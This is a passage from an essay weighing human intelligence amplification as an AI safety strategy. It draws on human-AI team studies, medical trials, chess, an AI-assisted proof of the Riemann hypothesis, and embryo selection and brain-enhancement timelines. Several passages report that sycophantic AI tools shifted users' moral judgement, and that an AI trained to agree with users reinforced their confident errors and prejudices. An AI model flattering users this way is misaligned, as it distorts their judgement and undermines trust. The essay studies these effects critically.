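The remaining premise is that people who become more capable keep the values they had. Engelbart's and Licklider's accounts give reasons for doubt. Engelbart counted language, meaning the concepts someone uses to divide up the world, as a means of augmentation. An officer whose software sorts applicants into "thin files" and "thick files" may come to see a young applicant as a thin file, and that will affect what seems fair to her. Licklider noticed that his choice of what to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on how much clerical work it involved. Someone free of that limit will pursue different things, even if their deeper values haven't changed.

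Ordinary learning also changes people's values, and few people would want a child's values to stay the same throughout school. The premise is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that enhancement changes values only in ways the person could examine and accept, as good teaching does. Learning is usually slow and comes with reasons, and friends and colleagues can object along the way. An AI tool that works gradually and shows its evidence has the same protections. A tool that flatters its user lacks them, and the sycophancy experiment showed that such a tool can shift moral judgement without teaching the user anything.

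Enhancement also resembles gaining power, which can make someone dangerous without changing their values. A person who no longer needs anyone's help has fewer reasons to listen to objections. One reader of *Cyborgism* observed that people with unlimited power tend to go "kind of crazy". If an enhanced brain needed guardrails to prevent this, the reader added, designing them would be the alignment problem again, with the extra requirement that the solution work inside a living brain. Branwen quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom making a similar point about an AI that only answers questions. Even if the AI works as intended, it could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and the operator might not use it for the common good.

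On the hopeful view, people cause much harm through ignorance, haste and failure to cooperate. Another reader compared humanity to "an infinitely strong infant" whose power grows faster than its ability to think and act coherently. On this view, technology has amplified human power, and intelligence amplification would help human judgement catch up. A loan officer who could see how a refusal affects a family, or how often freelancers with uneven incomes repay, might well decide more fairly without any change in her aims.

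How much intelligence amplification improves safety depends on why people do harm. Suppose a loan officer decides 30 files a day, makes three honest mistakes and knowingly approves one bad loan to a friend. A new tool lets her decide 300 files a day and cuts her rate of honest mistakes from 10% to 2%, so she now makes six a day. If she keeps favouring friends at the old rate, she also approves ten bad loans to them each day. Dishonesty then causes more than 60% of her bad decisions, up from a quarter, because the tool improved her judgement but didn't make her less willing to favour friends.

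Even if the person supplied all the aims, did all the steering and kept all her values, the combination might not be as safe as she was alone. She was safe partly because she could do so little. The argument therefore also has to assume that she would act as well with much greater ability. Her good record is weak evidence for that, because it comes from years of deciding 30 files a day with a manager nearby.

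Supporters could reply that society should spread enhanced abilities among many people who can check each other, and increase them slowly enough to notice when someone's judgement gets worse. That would help, though going slowly fits poorly with Engelbart's plan of using each gain to reach the next one sooner. The need to catch bad judgement also favours reversible changes, and tools that improve understanding over tools that increase what a person can do. An officer who suspects that a tool has distorted her judgement can stop using it for a month and decide some old files again. After a permanent change to her brain, she would have to rely on other people to tell her if her judgement had got worse.

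## Whether amplified humans can keep pace with AI

An amplified person has to compete with AI that works alone. If AI assesses loans better alone than with a loan officer, a bank that keeps the officer for safety gives up accuracy or speed, and a rival bank may not accept that trade. The important comparison is therefore between a person with AI and the AI alone. Most experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't, which is an easier test for the team to pass.

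### People with AI against AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

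Teams did best when the person was stronger than the AI, outperforming both the person and the AI working alone by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Tasks with a fixed set of options also produced losses (−0.27), while tasks that involved creating something produced a small gain (0.19) that could be due to chance.

In one set of experiments, people used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

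Most of those systems predate generative AI, but newer ones show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI and extract their results. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also included AI alone, and in those, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better member working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team result would be at about the 36th percentile of the better member's results.

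Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. Teams that divided the work into separate parts did better, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only an association. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models tested are probably well behind those of late 2026.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found the opposite when people could converse with AI. It analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, but people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve alone. In a second dataset, people saw an AI's advice and explanation but couldn't reply. They did worse than people without advice on every question the AI got wrong.

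This supports letting the loan officer question the agent instead of only showing her its recommendation. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI, so the bank's best assessor may not be its best supervisor. But both models in the study were old by 2026, and one, Llama-3.1-8B, was weaker than the average participant, so the result can't show that people would add as much to a model that gets nearly every question right.

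People might also improve with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the first meta-analysis, argues that experiments have made it harder for people to learn to adapt to their AI partner. That criticism is fair for experiments that last an hour, but the prospect of learning is less reassuring at the lending desk, where the officer waits years to find out whether a loan was sound and the agent changes in the meantime.

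### Evidence from medicine

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI sorted the scans into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and helped detect cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

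The trial is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can do better than pairs of radiologists, and with less work. It doesn't show that they also do better than AI alone, because it had no AI-only group.

Trials of written diagnosis have compared doctors using AI with AI alone. In one that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to improve on this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by changing how doctors and AI worked together. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they analysed the case first and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher.

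The redesign apparently closed most of the gap, but doctors working with the AI still didn't score higher than the AI alone. When the AI went second, the doctor's diagnoses may also have influenced it, which would make it a poor check on them. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did.

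*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and likewise found that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone. Some people already argue that doctors should leave certain tasks to AI. The medical information service epocrates describes a paper forecasting autonomous AI in some clinical work by 2030, and notes that two of its four authors hold commercial positions in autonomous care.

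### When overruling makes things worse

A team can do worse than its AI even if the person is competent and pays attention. Suppose the officer catches 60% of the agent's wrong recommendations and reverses 5% of its correct ones. The table shows what happens over 1,000 files as the agent improves while her skill stays the same.

| Agent's accuracy alone | Errors she catches | Correct recommendations she reverses | Team's accuracy |
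|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 91.5% |
| 95% | 30 | 47.5 | 93.3% |
| 98% | 12 | 49 | 94.3% |

The human reviewer raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points with the weakest agent but lowers it by 3.7 with the strongest, which makes few errors for her to catch and many correct recommendations that she can reverse by mistake. She stops improving accuracy once the agent's own accuracy passes about 92%. To improve on the strongest agent, she would have to reverse no more than about 1.2% of its correct recommendations.

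The team's accuracy rises in every row, so a bank that compared the team only with officers working alone would think the partnership was getting more valuable. However, the table gives all errors equal weight. If one of the 12 errors the officer catches would have ruined the bank, keeping her might be worth 49 small mistakes.

People also misjudge how much an AI's opinion adds to their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of the information they already had. If an officer and an agent both trust the same forged payslip, their two judgments count as one piece of evidence. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to a person alone or to the AI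 alone, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

Such a division of labour could keep people useful for longer. But somebody has to decide which cases go to people and which go to the AI, and people will get fewer cases as the AI improves.

### Agreeing with people or complementing them

A developer could instead design the AI to help with what people do badly. But people may stop trusting an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, a problem that *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* addresses. An AI trained to agree with them keeps their trust but can reinforce their mistakes.

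The paper assumes that people follow their own judgement when they are confident. When they aren't, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident. Suppose the officer would be right on 60% of the files she is unsure about, and the agent on 90%. If the agent agrees with her on 95% of the files she is sure about, she follows it on 95% of the unsure ones and gets 88.5% of those right. If it agrees on only 60%, she gets 78% right.

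The researchers' solution is to train one model to agree with the person and another to complement them, and to show the person advice from whichever model is more confident. They tested this with pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse.

| Type of AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
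| Trained to complement | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Switching between the two | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People alone would have been right 65.1% of the time, so the AI trained to agree made them less accurate, while switching helped them most. But the researchers simulated the human decisions, taking people's accuracy and confidence from a pilot study and modeling trust with a formula of their own. Real users might not behave as the formula assumes.

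The switching AI was also 7.5 points more accurate alone than with a person, even though the researchers had stopped training the models early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for people to contribute. If accuracy were the only aim, removing the person would be the obvious choice.

The method also has an ethical problem, because the agreeing model learns to reproduce people's confident judgements, including the wrong ones. If an officer is confidently prejudiced against freelancers, the agent would earn her trust on other files by confirming her prejudice on freelancers' files. A bank could reduce this danger by letting the agent agree with her only where repayment records support her judgement.

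### From chess to mathematics

Chess shows how a partnership between people and computers can change over a longer period. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In a 2005 tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two amateurs with three computers beat teams that included grandmasters. They won because they knew how to use their machines, and their win made human-computer teams look like a lasting way for people to keep pace with computers.

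But chess programs kept improving much faster than people. The highest rating any human player has reached is 2,882, while the best programs are rated around 3,600, though humans and programs are rated on separate lists. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 700 points lower can expect less than 2% of the points. Someone working with such a program can still choose an opening or decide which positions it should examine for longer, but overruling its choice of move will usually be a mistake.

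Mathematics may be changing in a similar way. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge describes setting the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler problem and finding where they might apply to the full one. Claude then supplied many of the surprising steps and, Alpöge wrote, "far outpaced me near the finish line."

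The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked it with the help of an AI coding agent and found no errors. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended, so Rubinstein's page sets out the five main theorems and explains why they express the hypothesis.

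People also want to understand the proof. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers, again with AI help. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen unproved assumptions, stated in ordinary mathematical terms. In this case, the human's role has shifted from finding the argument to choosing the problem, checking what was proved and trying to learn from it. This work matters, but a person can do it without keeping up with the AI while it works.

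This is one exceptional case, and it can't show how much Alpöge's guidance mattered, because it includes no attempt by Claude without that guidance. An AI also needs a way to tell good steps from bad ones, and mathematics provides an unusually clear test. Work at the AI companies is a better guide to tasks where success is harder to check.

### Who does the research at AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentage is less certain than the increase.

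OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of models, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. People chose which tasks to hand over and still did most of what the agents failed at. Someone also had to notice the failures.

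Both figures suggest that people are doing less of the research themselves and more supervising. Neither measures the human causal share discussed earlier, since a supervisor may change nothing or redirect a whole project.

The person can become the slowest part of a human-AI team. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 10 need human judgement. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 20 times faster, the project takes 14.5 hours, and human judgement takes up 69% of that time. A competitor that also hands the judgement to AI, with the same speedup, finishes in 5 hours. Making the person twice as fast would cut the team's time to 9.5 hours, still almost twice the competitor's.

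Amplifying a person's abilities is useful because her judgement is where extra ability would save the most time. But better tools may not be enough. If they speed up the machine's work more than the person's, she falls further behind with every improvement.

### Enhancing the brain directly

Some supporters of amplification would therefore change the brain itself. The forum post *Biological superintelligence* calls this a solution to AI safety, as long as it arrives before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The post's options include brain implants, genetic engineering and software copies of human brains.

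So far, brain implants have mainly restored abilities that people lost through illness or injury. In January 2024, Neuralink implanted its first device in a person, a paralysed man who used it to move a computer cursor. Willett and colleagues reported in 2023 that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. About one word in four was wrong when she used a large vocabulary.

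That is a great gain for someone who can't speak, but for a healthy loan officer it would be slower than talking. A faster connection also wouldn't necessarily help her think, since she can already read the agent's report faster than she can judge whether it is right. To help her think, an implant would have to improve her memory, attention or reasoning, which is much harder than reading the brain's instructions for movement or speech.

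Embryo selection is closer to existing medicine. A couple creates several embryos through IVF, a laboratory estimates a trait from each embryo's genes, and the couple implants the one with the highest score. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed that predicted IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. They estimated that the best of two embryos would then be about 4 points above average, the best of ten about 11.5, and the best of a hundred about 19. The gain grows slowly because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far.

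Those figures depend on genetic predictors much better than the ones available in 2014. Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) that choosing the top-scoring embryo would add only about 2.5 points with the predictors then available. Better predictors would increase the gain, but most couples have far fewer than a hundred embryos to choose from.

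Even a modest average gain could matter for research because it would produce more people with exceptional ability. If IQ has its usual spread, about 1 person in 740 scores above 145. Among the selected children, this would rise to about 1 in 78 if the average increased by 11.5 points, and to about 1 in 430 if it increased by 2.5. But good researchers need more than a high IQ, and the effect on AI safety would depend on how many parents took part and what their children chose to do.

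The main problem is time, because a child conceived in 2027 would be about 25 before starting independent research, in the early 2050s. Shulman and Bostrom also considered selecting over several generations of cells in the laboratory. This might give much larger gains without waiting for each generation to grow up, although the final child would still have to grow up before contributing.

Brain emulation would copy an adult brain into software that could run faster than the original, so there would be no need to wait for a child to grow up. In 2024, researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. A working copy would also need details of how the neurons behave and change, which a wiring map doesn't provide.

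*Biological superintelligence* also includes coarser brain simulations among its options. These might be easier to build, but they weaken the argument for safety, because a machine that only roughly resembles a brain need not have any particular person's values. A commenter on the post treats brain-like AI as another kind of AI that researchers might have to align.

### Comparing the timetables

Forecasts put major AI advances much less than a human generation away. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028. His co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly expects AGI within two to three years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These dates are uncertain because definitions of AGI vary and all three sources work on the technology they are predicting.

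AGI could arrive much later than forecast and still come too soon for embryo selection to help. If it arrived in 2040, a child conceived in 2027 would be about 12. Forecasts can also be too late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

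*Biological superintelligence* suggests that AI below the human level could speed up the necessary biology. This is plausible for designing genetic predictors or analysing brain scans. But AI can't make a child grow up faster, and the same AI would probably speed up AI research too. The commenter thinks brain emulation and useful implants are both unlikely to arrive before AGI, and that altering adults' genes would be harder and more limited than altering embryos'. The commenter cites no evidence for this general impression, but the state of the technology supports it.

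### Enhancement during a halt

Some who favour enhancement accept that it can't keep pace with AI, so they want to halt AI development. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. They want to use the time to make people more intelligent, in the hope that enhanced researchers could solve the alignment problem where today's have failed.

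Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof explains the urgency. He expects the methods behind it to work for anything developers can test conclusively, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, to a company producing a million tons of uranium that is partly enriched but not yet weapons-grade. OpenAI's figures show that its agents still fail at many research tasks, which is some reason for caution about his prediction. But their success rate on tasks of a few hours doubled in seven months.

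If AI development were halted, an enhanced person would only need to understand AI well enough to make it safe before development resumed. She would no longer need to work faster than AI or improve on its answers. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found would then be a weak objection, since a team can be less accurate than its AI on loan files and still learn how the AI works.

The proposal then depends first on how long the halt lasts. If the halt had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 47% chance of lasting the 25 years a selected child needs to grow up and train. At 1% a year, it would have about a 78% chance. A safe way to enhance adults would shorten the wait, so supporters have good reason to put more effort into enhancing adults than embryos, even if adults are harder to enhance.

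Governments would also have to decide what the halt covers. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Large data centres are easy to find, but a limit on chips becomes less effective as researchers discover ways to train the same model with fewer of them, so Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict that research too. Governments would also have to decide whether scientists could keep using existing AI to study the brain, which might shorten the halt but would keep capable systems in use.

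Finally, enhanced people would have to use their ability for safety. Some could build the forbidden AI instead, and they would be better at it than anyone before them. It is also uncertain whether enhancement would preserve their values. Supporters could reply that a halt, unlike a race, gives society time to watch for such problems. But that is true only while the halt lasts. If it collapsed after 15 years, the first selected children would still be at school, and AI developers could resume with faster chips and everything they had learned before the halt.
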